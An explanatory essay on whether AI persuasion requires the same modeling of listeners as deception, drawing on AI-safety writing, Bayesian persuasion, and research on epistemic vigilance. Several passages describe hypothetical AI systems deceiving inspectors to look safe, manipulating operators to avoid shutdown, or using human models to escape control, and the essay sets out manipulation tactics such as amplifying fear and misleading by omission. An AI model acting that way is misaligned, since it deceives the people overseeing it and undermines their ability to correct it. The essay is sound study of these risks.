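# Does Persuading People at Scale Require the Same Human Modeling as Deception?

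## What persuasion, deception and a model of the listener are

AI persuasion is when an AI system changes people's beliefs or choices by communicating with them. Today these systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce language from very large bodies of text, and the persuasion usually happens in conversation. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether a system that persuades well must, for the same reasons, be able to deceive well. The disagreement matters in practice because some people who fear advanced AI would like a more limited AI to help warn others about it.

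Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe one version of the idea in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues against building superhuman AI. Years earlier, senior figures in AI had suggested to them that a powerful AI with strong rhetorical skills could convince politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only have to talk, so it would not need robots or a biology laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that superhuman persuasion probably requires modeling people in detail and manipulating them extensively. They add that if good argument is enough, people can present the argument now.

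Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes something milder. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he lists "convincingly demonstrating the risk posed by unaligned AI" among the ways aligned systems (those that reliably do what their developers intend) could reduce the danger, and he denies that any single act has to be decisive. An AI that helps researchers catch another AI misbehaving might persuade a legislator with almost no model of that legislator. An AI that has to win over a hostile minister in private may need a much more detailed model of its listener. Whether such a system would already need the abilities that make an AI dangerous therefore depends on what kind of persuasion the plan relies on, and on what "need" means.

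### Honest and dishonest influence

Suppose a safety bill would require developers to let outside testers examine their models before release and to report serious accidents to a regulator. Someone deploys an AI advocate, an AI system that argues to people for a position, to argue for the bill. The advocate talks separately with a parent who worries about her daughter's use of chatbots, a software engineer, and a legislator who has not decided how to vote.

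*Persuasion* here means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them, whether honestly or not. If the legislator starts the conversation undecided and ends it intending to vote yes, the advocate has persuaded her, whatever it told her. Some authors use the word only when the methods are honest. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) uses it in the wide sense, partly because people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion are likely to mix honest and manipulative methods. Persuasion in this sense can also happen without anyone intending it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how the Google engineer Blake Lemoine came to believe, after conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, that the model was sentient, although Google had not intended to convince him of that.

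*Rational persuasion* works by giving reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. The advocate shows the engineer reports of outside tests that found faults before a release, explains how the testers worked, and leaves him to look for flaws. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, holds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

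*Manipulation* bypasses or subverts the listener's reasoning, with or without falsehood. The parent mentions that she lies awake at night. The advocate keeps returning to this, describes a real case of a harmed child in more and more detail, and asks her to sign a petition when she is most frightened. Everything the advocate says may be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including one very close to the advocate's, which is to focus a person's attention on something she fears and then heighten the fear. The list also includes guilt trips, nagging and threats to withdraw friendship, which don't require false statements either. Philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common. Coercion, by contrast, restricts the choices themselves.

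*Deception* is intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief, by false statements or by misleading true ones. The advocate tells the legislator that it has heard no objection to the bill from any laboratory, but it has asked none. The legislator concludes from this true statement that the industry accepts the bill, which is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the most common definition of lying, which requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. By that definition, the advocate has deceived the legislator without lying to her.

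*Misleading by omission* is saying only true things while withholding others that would change the listener's conclusion. Suppose the engineer asks whether the bill would improve testing. The advocate answers accurately and at length but never mentions that the bill also covers open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The engineer maintains one in his spare time. He ends up supporting the bill, but he would have opposed it if he had known about that clause. On the encyclopedia's account, nobody can lie by omission, because lying requires a statement. It is less settled whether an omission can be deception. The abstract of the same entry lists among its open questions whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or can also be keeping people from true ones. On the definition used here, the advocate deceives the engineer if it withholds the clause so that he will believe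 the bill doesn't affect his project.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, built a game that isolates this kind of influence. A persuader has to get a target to choose the persuader's favorite of three policy proposals, and the game blocks false statements. The target lacks four facts about the proposals. It switches to the persuader's favorite if it learns a particular two of them, but chooses something else if it learns all four. The persuader can therefore win only by revealing some of the facts and withholding the rest.

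The boundary is harder to draw outside a game, since no advocate can say everything and any selection of facts favors some conclusion. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when a speaker uses facts selectively. *The Ethics of Manipulation* raises this worry even about nutrition labels, which print accurate numbers but may still nudge shoppers to choose by health rather than taste. Under the definition above, the test is whether the missing fact would have changed the listener's conclusion. This test is awkward for an honest advocate, who needs some idea of what would change that conclusion in order to apply it.

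The word "intentionally" raises a different problem, since researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen avoid this problem by defining strategic deception by behavior. A system deceives strategically if it can produce true output when instructions or rewards favor truth, and produces misleading output when they favor that. Here, a model that invents a statistic about the bill, and would have done so whatever the incentives, counts as making an error, though Jones and Bergen call that deception too, in a broad sense. The behavioral reading of "intentionally" is enough for most purposes, and researchers can test it by changing the incentives and observing the system's output.

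### What a persuader can know about a listener

A *listener model* is whatever a persuader represents, explicitly or implicitly, about the people it addresses and how they will respond. Burtell and Woodside describe Cicero, a program with a fairly explicit listener model, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy. Cicero predicted the other players' intentions and shaped its messages to fit them. A chatbot that has absorbed from its training text how engineers tend to argue also has a listener model, though nobody could point to it. Listener models differ in depth, and the example of the engineer can illustrate four levels.

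An advocate with an *audience-level model* has a rough idea of what most people in a population know, care about and can follow. It can assume that software engineers understand what a test is, that many of them dislike vague legal wording, and that they will want to see the method behind a number. It has no information about any particular engineer and would send them all the same message.

A *stated-reasons model* contains only what the person has said he believes and why. The engineer has typed that he opposes the bill because it applies only to models above a fixed amount of training computation, and that any such threshold will be out of date in two years. The advocate can now answer that objection, but it has no information about his age, his temper, or whether the objection is his real one.

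A *personal profile* includes demographics, traits, emotions or weak points, whether the person gave them or the system inferred them. The advocate's profile of him now includes that he is 41, that he lost a job last year, that he maintains an open-weight model in the evenings, and that his clipped replies suggest he hates condescension. Jones and Bergen point out that language models are well placed to collect such information, because their output is sensitive to writing style and subtler cues, and they can ask for it directly. *Personalization* means adapting a message to information about the individual who receives it, and it can draw on stated reasons as well as on a profile.

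With a *causal listener model*, the advocate predicts how each possible message would change this engineer's beliefs and choices. For example, the advocate might predict that he will change his mind if he first reads the clause that lets the regulator revise the threshold, but will stop reading if the opening line mentions extinction. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) phrase the question this model helps answer as "if I say X, what impact will that have on my target?"

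This last depth draws on a concept from psychology called *theory of mind*, the ability to understand behavior in terms of beliefs, desires and other mental states. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and does not see it being moved to a box, and the person being tested is asked where she will look for it. Someone who answers "in the basket" may understand that Sally holds a false belief, but could also reach that answer by applying the rule "people look for things where they last saw them", without attributing beliefs to anybody. Moore and colleagues therefore separate *associative* theory of mind, which maps cues to likely behavior, from *causal* theory of mind, which treats mental states as the causes of behavior. *Planning theory of mind* means using this causal understanding to plan what to ask and say in order to change another mind.

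A persuader with a planning theory of mind can see that asking a question before making its case would improve its chances. Let $s$ be the engineer's real objection and $m$ the message. A causal listener model gives the probability $P(\text{support} \mid m, s)$, and a persuader who only wants agreement picks the $m$ that makes it largest. Suppose that the engineer objects either to the threshold or to the paperwork, with equal probability, and that the advocate has one message for each objection. The right message wins him over with probability 0.6 and the wrong one with probability 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If the advocate guesses, the probability of success is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If the advocate first asks him what bothers him, and he answers truthfully, it rises to 0.6.

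The question in that example draws only on a stated reason, so the four depths are not strictly ordered. The first three differ in what the persuader knows about the listener, whereas a causal model is a way of using that information. A persuader can reason causally from one typed sentence, or have a detailed profile and not use it to predict anything. This matters for safety because withholding personal data from an AI advocate does not by itself stop it from working out which sentence would persuade the listener.

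### What "requires" and "the same" can mean

The disputed claim is that persuading people at scale requires the same modeling of them as deceiving them does. Both "requires" and "the same" are ambiguous, and much of the disagreement comes from people using these terms differently.

"Requires" can mean that a persuader without a detailed model of the listener has no effect at all, which a single generic leaflet that shifts opinion would refute. It can also mean that a persuader needs such a model to match the best persuaders. The leaflet wouldn't refute that claim; testing it would require comparing strong persuaders with and without the model. Or the word can refer to what training produces. Developers who reward a system for changing minds may end up with one that models its listeners in detail because such modeling helps, whether or not the task requires it. Showing that persuasion *can*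 succeed without the model would then be little reassurance about what a given training method will produce.

Persuasion and deception can involve "the same" modeling in three senses: the same information, the same computation or the same aim. An honest advocate and a deceiver may both have read that the engineer distrusts fixed thresholds. They may also both run through possible messages and predict his reaction to each. In this example, though, their aims differ. The honest advocate wants him to reach a view that will survive his learning the rest of the facts, so it shows him the revision clause and tells him that open-weight models are covered, while the deceiver just wants him to say yes. Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about the shared computation. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that whatever machinery lets an AI predict people so well can in principle serve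 any other problem the AI is trying to solve, including how to escape its operators' control. Shared information would be much less alarming, since a good teacher and a good swindler also have that in common.

Three positions recur in the debate. One is that a system able to persuade many people must model their beliefs, emotions and weak points just as a manipulator does, so a persuasive AI is already close to a dangerous one. Another is that accurate evidence and clear argument change minds with only a rough picture of the audience. The third is that honest and dishonest persuaders have the same knowledge of the listener but use it differently. The claim that the very best persuaders run a causal model of each listener is compatible with the claim that a page of accurate evidence moves the average reader.

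## The case that persuaders and deceivers need the same model of people

The strong claim grew out of a worry about planning in general. An AI that plans well has to predict its surroundings, including the people in them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied this to the programmers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve problems across most fields. Whether such a system achieves its goals depends largely on what its programmers believe and want, so it can choose actions for their effect on the programmers' minds as well as on the physical world. In MIRI's example, a program predicts that passing a safety inspection will help it achieve its goals, so it acts to look safer than it is. Because the program has to predict people in order to be useful, it can evaluate deceiving the inspectors as one more plan,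 even if nobody built it to deceive.

A system built to persuade acquires the model of people needed for deception sooner than other systems do, because its task requires predicting people. It could use the same predictions to reassure an operator who is about to switch it off. The strong claim, that persuasion and deception need the same model, concerns ability rather than motive. Someone who holds this claim can accept that the system has never lied and still think it dangerous, since only its goals would keep it from manipulating people.

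### Why knowing the judges weakens their judgment

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and MIRI, give the most detailed reasons for keeping models of people out of powerful AI systems. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from what people approve of with limited information and time. They use "human model" to mean a model of what people approve of, such as a program that predicts very accurately whether people will say yes or no to a described outcome.

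Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on invented city data, and the designs seem reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Kumar and Garrabrant think the developers should trust these designs more if the system produced them without modeling humans. A system that models what people approve of will produce designs that are partly good and partly suited to winning approval. The developers can't tell when a design wins their approval without being good, because their approval is the only test they have.

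The argument rests on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A small example with invented numbers shows how it works. Half of the system's designs are sound, and each of the others has one serious flaw, which may be in any of ten parts of the design. A panel of auditors checks nine parts properly and overlooks one, and which part it overlooks varies from panel to panel. The panel approves every design in which it finds no flaw. Let $F$ be the part with the flaw and $B$ the part that the panel overlooks. Their mutual information is

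$$I(F;B)=\sum_{f,b}p(f,b)\,\log_2\frac{p(f,b)}{p(f)\,p(b)}.$$

If the system has no information about the panel, $F$ and $B$ are independent and $I(F;B)=0$. A flawed design then passes one time in ten, and the probability that an approved design is sound is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 0.91. If the system instead has an accurate model of the panel, it can generate many designs and keep only those the model predicts the panel will approve. Any flaw in those designs will be in the overlooked part, so the mutual information rises to $\log_2 10$, about 3.3 bits, and every flawed design passes. If half of the submitted designs are still flawed, the probability that an approved design is sound falls to 0.5. Approval then gives no information about whether a design is sound, although the system never aimed to hide anything.

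Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to teaching to the test. A student who studies the material gets a test score that reflects her knowledge fairly well. If she studies past tests instead, her score mostly reflects her ability to pass tests, and the higher it goes, the less it reflects her knowledge of the material. They concede that avoiding human models doesn't remove the problem. Developers who reject bad-looking designs, debug the system and run it again also select, over many rounds, for designs that fool them. But this selection is weaker and less frequent than a search inside the system that uses a model of the auditors at every step.

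The argument is stronger for persuasion than for transit design. Approval of a transit design is a check on work done for another purpose, but a persuader's purpose is to win approval. The software engineer who looks for holes in the advocate's case for the safety bill is both the person the advocate wants to persuade and the only one checking its case. If the advocate chose its arguments because it predicted that he would find no fault with them, then his failure to find any is poor evidence that the bill is good. This problem particularly threatens rational persuasion, which depends on the listener's scrutiny.

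How much harm a listener model does depends on what it contains. In the example above, the harm came from knowing the panel's blind spot. Knowing that the engineer distrusts fixed thresholds is different, because it lets the advocate predict where he will look hardest. If the advocate uses that knowledge to answer his objection properly, his audit is no weaker. Holders of the strong claim can reply that a system that knows where the engineer looks can often infer what he leaves unchecked.

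### Bugs in a system that knows people

In their other main argument, Kumar and Garrabrant suppose that developers have a sound theory of safe AI but make a mistake in carrying it out. They picture a space of possible systems in which two systems are close if a small error could turn one into the other. Developers may end up with a system close to the one they intended, so they want everything near the intended design to be safe too. They write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", because a system with accurate models of people is close to one that uses those models against them.

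The AI advocate's developers reward it for leaving the engineer with accurate beliefs about the bill, which they measure with a short quiz. If one of the developers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the advocate would search for the messages after which the engineer scores worst. With a good causal listener model, it would find them and become a deceiver without learning anything new about him. The same error in a program that solves abstract puzzles would produce bad solutions and little else. Kumar and Garrabrant also use a flipped sign as a toy example, and conclude that, whatever the chance of a catastrophic bug, the very worst outcomes are more likely in a system that has learned about people.

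"Close" could mean that the human model makes the error more likely or that it makes the consequences worse, and the example supports only the second. A flipped sign is equally easy to type in both programs. The point about severity doesn't need the metaphor, which can make the argument seem more precise than it is, since nobody has measured distances in design space.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim that their arguments are decisive, and they list several difficulties. It is hard to say what a system without human models would be useful for. Even a transit problem contains information about its riders, and an abstract puzzle contains some about its designer. They also think that an AI trained in an artificially generated world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. Large language models learn from human text, so an AI advocate built on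 one will have some human model whatever its developers prefer. If having any human model put a system close to manipulation, a chatbot that helps with cooking would be as close as a political persuader. The strong claim can therefore single out persuaders only if it is about how deep the model is or how hard the system searches with it.

### A proposal for an AI that does not model minds

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that builders might design if they took the worry literally. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them by Yudkowsky on AI alignment. A genie, in Arbital's terms, is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user. A behaviorist genie understands matter and machines, but it can represent minds only with a short approved list of simple models. The name refers to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which avoided talk of what goes on inside people's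 heads. Arbital says the restriction might reduce several dangers, including that the AI deceives or manipulates its programmers and that it simulates people in enough detail to make them sapient.

The behaviorist genie proposal reverses a common intuition about which AI systems are safe. The senior figures who suggested an AI that would only talk to politicians thought it safer than one with laboratories and robots. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that the behaviorist genie might be able to invent nanotechnology, but the genie could hardly hold a conversation with a politician. Someone who thinks that knowledge of people is what makes an AI dangerous would consider the AI that only talks the riskier design.

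Such a genie would be hard to build. Its developers would need a reliable way to detect whenever it models a human or anything humans partly affect, which would seem to include road traffic and the price of steel. Human monitors could instead approve each new subject, but Arbital notes that the system might request approval for a new one every second.

Christiano, in a comment on the page, thought the idea too improbable to be worth much attention. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He would take such a failure as a sign of a deeper problem that would probably cause trouble in some other way even if the AI never thought about people. His objection also bears on the strong claim, since knowledge of people does little harm in an AI with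 sound goals, and withholding it from an AI with unsound goals may only postpone the trouble.

One detail of the proposal counts against the strong claim. Arbital allows that the genie might have a better model of its programmers than of anyone else, good enough to grasp some of their intentions but not good enough to manipulate them psychologically. This assumes that a system can understand people to some extent and still be unable to manipulate them. If so, an audience-level model might well be limited enough to qualify, and an advocate with such a model could state a case without the abilities the restriction is meant to prevent.

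### The same problem with and without the truth

The strong claim has a short mathematical version. Let $b$ be the belief that a persuader wants the listener to hold, $\ell$ the persuader's model of the listener, $M$ the set of all possible messages, and $T$ the messages that contain only true statements. A persuader who never lies solves

$$\max_{m\in T}\;P(b\mid m,\ell),$$

and a deceiver solves

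$$\max_{m\in M}\;P(b\mid m,\ell).$$

The term $P(b\mid m,\ell)$ contains everything about the listener, and it is the same in both problems. A developer can turn a program for the first problem into a program for the second by deleting the restriction to $T$. In an overview of formal models of persuasion, Little (2023) counts any attempt to change a receiver's beliefs or behavior to something "more favorable" as persuasion, so the definition covers both programs.

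A persuader who stays within $T$ can still be dishonest, since $T$ includes the reply that misled the engineer by omission. An honest advocate needs $\ell$ to recognize such messages, and so may need as good a listener model as the deceiver does.

### The prosecutor and the judge

An example from economics shows how much a persuader can gain from knowing the listener, even if it never lies and the listener is perfectly rational. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both believe that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one equally bad, so she convicts whenever she thinks guilt is at least 50 percent likely. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask the experts. He must report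 the full result truthfully, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

With no investigation the judge always acquits. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts the guilty 30 percent and nobody else. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for a fraction $x$ of the innocent ones. When the judge sees a result that points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is

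$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7x}.$$

The prosecutor wants $x$ as large as possible, but the probability of guilt after an incriminating result must not fall below the judge's threshold $t$. The largest value that works is $x=\frac{0.3\,(1-t)}{0.7\,t}$, and the judge then convicts a share $0.3/t$ of defendants. For $t=0.5$, this gives $x=3/7$, and the judge convicts 60 percent of defendants even though she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

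When the judge convicts, she believes the defendant is guilty with a probability of exactly half, and she is right. But the investigation doesn't help her decide more cases correctly. Out of 100 cases, she would have decided 70 correctly by acquitting everyone, and with the prosecutor's investigation she still decides 70 correctly, 40 acquittals and 30 convictions. The prosecutor told her only the truth, but he used his knowledge of her threshold to get all the benefit of the information.

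That knowledge has to be right. Suppose the judge's real threshold is 0.6. An investigation designed for a threshold of 0.5 raises her belief in guilt only to 0.5 when it points to guilt, so she acquits everyone. Setting $t=0.6$ in the formula gives the investigation he should have chosen, which flags 2/7 of the innocent as guilty.

| Investigation | Convictions if her threshold is 0.5 | Convictions if her threshold is 0.6 |
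|---|---|---|
| Reveals the whole truth | 30% | 30% |
| Flags 3/7 of the innocent | 60% | 0% |
| Flags 2/7 of the innocent | 50% | 50% |

In *Wrongful Conviction, Persuasion and Loss Aversion*, Robertson (2018) proves a general version of this for judges who mind convicting an innocent person more than they value a correct verdict. If the prosecutor underestimates how much the judge minds, persuasion fails completely, and if he overestimates it, he gets fewer convictions than he could. When this aversion is set to a value taken from experiments, the judge needs to be about 79 percent sure to convict, and the best investigation convicts 38 percent of defendants, only eight points more than revealing the plain truth would. The prosecutor also has to know the judge's starting belief. If she thinks that 25 percent of defendants are guilty rather than 30, the investigation that flags 3/7 of the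 innocent leaves her at about 44 percent, and again she acquits everyone. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who is too inexperienced to know the prior that the judge knows.

The table also shows that a sender may need to know little about the receiver. A prosecutor who is sure only that the threshold is no higher than 0.6 can choose the investigation in the last row and get a 50 percent conviction rate whichever judge he faces. If he argues before many judges, half with each threshold, he averages 55 percent when he knows each judge's threshold and tailors the investigation to her, and 50 percent when he uses the best single investigation for all of them. Most of his gain over telling the plain truth comes from a rough fact about judges in general, and the individual profiles add five points. Other numbers would divide the gain differently, but the example does not support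 the idea that persuasion at scale needs a detailed picture of each person.

Permission to lie would not help the prosecutor against this judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that their truthful sender gains at least as much as a sender in any other communication game, including games in which he can say anything without penalty, because a rational listener who knows that the sender can lie discounts what he says. In the two formulas above, $P(b\mid m,\ell)$ therefore stays the same only if the listener doesn't notice that the restriction to $T$ has gone. If the judge wrongly believed that every result pointing to guilt was conclusive, the prosecutor could flag every defendant and convict 100 percent of them. A deceiver therefore needs to know what the listener believes about the speaker and how she might find out that she is wrong, both of which the truthful prosecutor can ignore.

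The prosecutor's interest in tailoring also depends on what he wants. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to a lobbyist who wants to influence a politician and must decide what study to fund. The politician wants the policy that is best for society, and the lobbyist wants a weighted average of that policy and a fixed extreme one. If the socially best policy has more than half the weight, the lobbyist does best by funding a study that reveals everything. If it has less than half, he does best by funding no study. Both results hold however extreme the fixed policy is. So a sender whose preferences depend closely enough on the facts gains nothing from tailoring a partial disclosure to the listener.

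Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, put language models in the prosecutor's role and had them persuade other language models. They report that training considerably raised even a small model's persuasive success, and that the improvement carried over to listeners with other architectures, so at least part of what the small model learned was not specific to one listener. But during training, the prompt told the sender the listener's initial beliefs, payoffs and available actions. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn to persuade when it is given a model of the listener, but not how well it would persuade without one.

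### Whether the model is necessary or only useful

The weakest step in the case is the one from "a listener model helps" to "persuasion requires a listener model." In the prosecutor example, a prosecutor who knows nothing about the judge and reveals everything still convicts all 30 guilty defendants in 100 cases. Knowing the judge's threshold gets him 30 more convictions, all of innocent people. The listener model therefore doesn't help him when his claim is true and the evidence can settle it.

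The example leaves out many of the reasons an honest advocate would find a model of the listener useful. The judge has unlimited patience, understands every report and never stops reading because the opening line annoyed her. The evidence in her cases can establish guilt with certainty, but no outside test of an AI model will prove that a safety bill is wise. An advocate with ten minutes of a legislator's attention and evidence that points both ways has to choose what to show first, and knowing the legislator helps it choose.

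Even so, the prosecutor needed to know only two numbers, the judge's starting belief and her threshold, and not her fears or weak points. This example supports the view that a truthful persuader and a deceiver run the same kind of calculation, but it doesn't show that they need the same detailed model of a person. Moore and colleagues have reported language models that persuade people without inferring what those people think.

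## The case that evidence and argument need only a rough picture of the audience

The prosecutor who reveals everything needs no model of the judge, and people who think persuasion takes little knowledge of the listener see the same pattern in ordinary argument. An honest advocate can point to evidence that listeners can examine for themselves, and what they find is mostly what persuades them. The advocate needs to understand the audience only as a group, in order to choose which evidence to point to.

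Readers can also do much of the tailoring themselves. Suppose the AI advocate for the safety bill publishes a page that answers the ten most common objections. The software engineer who distrusts fixed thresholds reads the answer about thresholds, and the legislator reads the one about costs. The advocate doesn't have to know who either of them is. A deceiver takes a bigger risk with such a page, because a reader may go straight to the part that is false.

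### What a deceiver needs to know in addition

Suppose the advocate tells the engineer that outside testers found a serious fault in a model after the developer's own tests had missed it. If this is true and the testers published a report, the advocate has a fairly simple job. It finds the report, explains how the testers worked and sends him the link. If he asks something unexpected, it looks up the answer. If he already knows about the case, or checks it, he finds that the advocate was right.

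Now suppose the testers found nothing, and the advocate invents the fault. To keep him convinced, it needs to know several more things:

1. **What he already knows.** If he has read the developer's release notes, the invented fault must not contradict them.
2. **What he can verify.** If the advocate names a real testing company, he can write to it. If it names nobody, he has nothing to check, but he also has less reason to believe the story.
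3. **What would raise his suspicion.** A report without a method section would bother this engineer, though the parent might not notice. The advocate also has to know how far he trusts it to begin with.
4. **Which earlier lies must stay consistent.** If it told him on Monday that the fault exposed passwords, every later answer about dates, names and repairs has to fit that story. So does whatever it tells the legislator, if the two might compare notes.

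The truthful version required none of this. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) similarly notes in a footnote that if a true and a false message would serve a speaker equally well, the true one may be preferable because it is generally easier to manage.

A larger audience makes the lie harder to maintain. If each listener independently has a 1 percent chance of catching the invented fault and exposing it publicly, the probability that at least one of 300 listeners does so is $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95 percent. A deceiver could lower this risk by learning what each listener knows and telling each a suitable version, which gives it a reason to model listeners in detail that an honest advocate doesn't have.

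The list applies mainly to lies that must survive checking. A deceiver who needs only one signature and doesn't mind being exposed later can ignore most of it. Misleading by omission also requires little knowledge of the audience. When the advocate hid the clause on open-weight models from the engineer, it had no false story to maintain and only had to know that he hadn't read the clause. The honest advocate can avoid this kind of deception by giving everyone a summary of all the main clauses, without knowing which one matters to the engineer. The summary may omit a rare concern, but he can ask about it.

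### How well people check what they hear

The argument so far assumes that listeners check what they are told. Sperber and colleagues claim that people have mental mechanisms for *epistemic vigilance*, which means watching for the risk of being misinformed by others. Their reason is partly evolutionary. Speakers often gain by misleading, so if listeners couldn't protect themselves, listening would stop being worthwhile and communication would break down. They compare vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people's trust that others won't collide with them depends on everyone paying some attention to everyone else.

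Listeners are vigilant both about whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning and about whether the content fits what they already believe. If Lucy says Gil is 22 and you thought he was a doctor, you notice the conflict because medical training takes years. You then have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. Sperber and colleagues think checking content this way takes little extra effort, because understanding a remark already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

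A listener who wouldn't take a speaker's word for a conclusion may still accept it if it follows from premises he already believes or can check. Argument is therefore useful to an AI advocate, since many people will have no reason to trust the AI itself.

A well-known experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues seemed to show that people believe first and check later. Participants read statements about invented word meanings, such as "A Monishna is a star," each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted them during the signal, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to examine these statements, because it made no difference to them whether a statement was false. When other researchers repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as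 "Patrick is a good father," participants no longer accepted them automatically.

In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), Mercier reviews the wider evidence and concludes that people check messages against their background beliefs, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and evaluate arguments critically. He argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion by politicians, advertisers and religious leaders fail. According to Mindscape's *Hugo Mercier on Reasoning and Skepticism* (2023), he thinks people err more by rejecting claims that don't fit their opinions than by believing too much.

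Vigilance gives the case for rough models only limited support. It explains why a good argument can work on strangers, but it doesn't show that a generic one will. If people reject most messages that don't fit what they think, they will reject many honest ones too, and an advocate who knows what they think could choose premises they accept.

Some writers also doubt that vigilance protects people well. A *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the website Traditions of Conflict agrees that writers have exaggerated human gullibility, but finds the claim that vigilance makes successful deception rare far less persuasive. Sperber and colleagues themselves report that people are poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training. Michaelian, in *The Evolution of Testimony*, uses research on lie detection to argue that communication is reliable mostly because speakers are honest,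 rather than because listeners are vigilant. If he is right, people might not have the same protection against a machine with no habit of honesty and no reputation to lose.

### Methods that favor whoever is right

In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes two kinds of weapon for winning disputes. Violence is symmetric, because it works equally well for the side that is right and the side that is wrong. He thinks stirring documentaries and emotional rhetoric are symmetric too. Health officials can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to research the company paid for. Logical debate is asymmetric, because in good conditions the side that is right can present better evidence.

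A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the dispute is whether outside testing finds more faults than testing by developers, and that researchers have run 50 independent comparisons. If the claim is true, each comparison favors it with probability 0.6, and if it is false, with probability 0.4. A favorable result therefore multiplies a listener's odds on the claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and an unfavorable one divides them by 1.5. After $f$ favorable and $u$ unfavorable results,

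$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times 1.5^{\,f-u}.$$

If the claim is true, a typical set of comparisons has 30 favorable and 20 unfavorable results, which multiplies the odds by about 58. Someone who started out 50 percent confident in the claim ends at 98 percent, and someone who started at 10 percent ends at 86 percent. If the claim is false, a typical set has 20 favorable and 30 unfavorable results, which divides the odds by about 58.

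The multiplier is the same for every listener, so an advocate who shows all 50 results doesn't need to know what anyone believed beforehand. The prosecutor needed to know the judge's starting belief only because he wanted to reveal part of the truth. A documentary that either side could have made equally well has a multiplier of 1, so it shouldn't change the beliefs of anyone who knows that.

Real debates rarely meet the conditions for this. Alexander requires two people who both want the conversation, respect each other, stay on the subject, have no audience to impress and can look up simple facts. He admits that such debate is slow and does not scale. When he published a case against voting for Donald Trump, several of Trump's supporters wrote that it was reasonable or had shifted some of their views, but he saw no sudden conversions. He selected these comments from his own readers, who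 had chosen to read a long argument, so they don't show how the public would respond.

An AI advocate can hold thousands of patient private conversations at once, so debating one person at a time need not be as slow as Alexander feared. But it can't make the other person want to debate. Alexander's argument also supports the side that is right, which may not be the side with good intentions. If the safety bill wouldn't reduce accidents, an asymmetric method should make the advocate lose.

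### Different groups move in the same direction

The calculation treats listeners as ideal reasoners. Many people believe that in politics, listeners twist unwelcome evidence to fit what they already think, so an argument aimed at opponents may even strengthen their opposition. If this were usual, an advocate would need to know each listener's loyalties before speaking.

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021), the political scientist Alexander Coppock tested this using 23 survey experiments in which randomly chosen participants received facts or arguments about a policy and others did not. People from different groups generally changed their views in the direction of the information, and by similar amounts. A typical opinion piece, video or summary of research moved average support by about five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much opinions vary). After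 ten days, a third to a half of the effect remained.

In one of the experiments, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby gave participants a newspaper article of about 1,000 words in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax. The experiment included 860 workers from an online labor market and 518 policy professionals, who all then rated a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favor). The standard errors show roughly how far chance might have moved each estimate.

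| Participants | Average effect of reading the article | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Republican online workers | 1.13 points | 0.20 |
| Democratic online workers | 0.54 points | 0.15 |
| Republican professionals | 0.52 points | 0.25 |
| Democratic professionals | 0.29 points | 0.20 |

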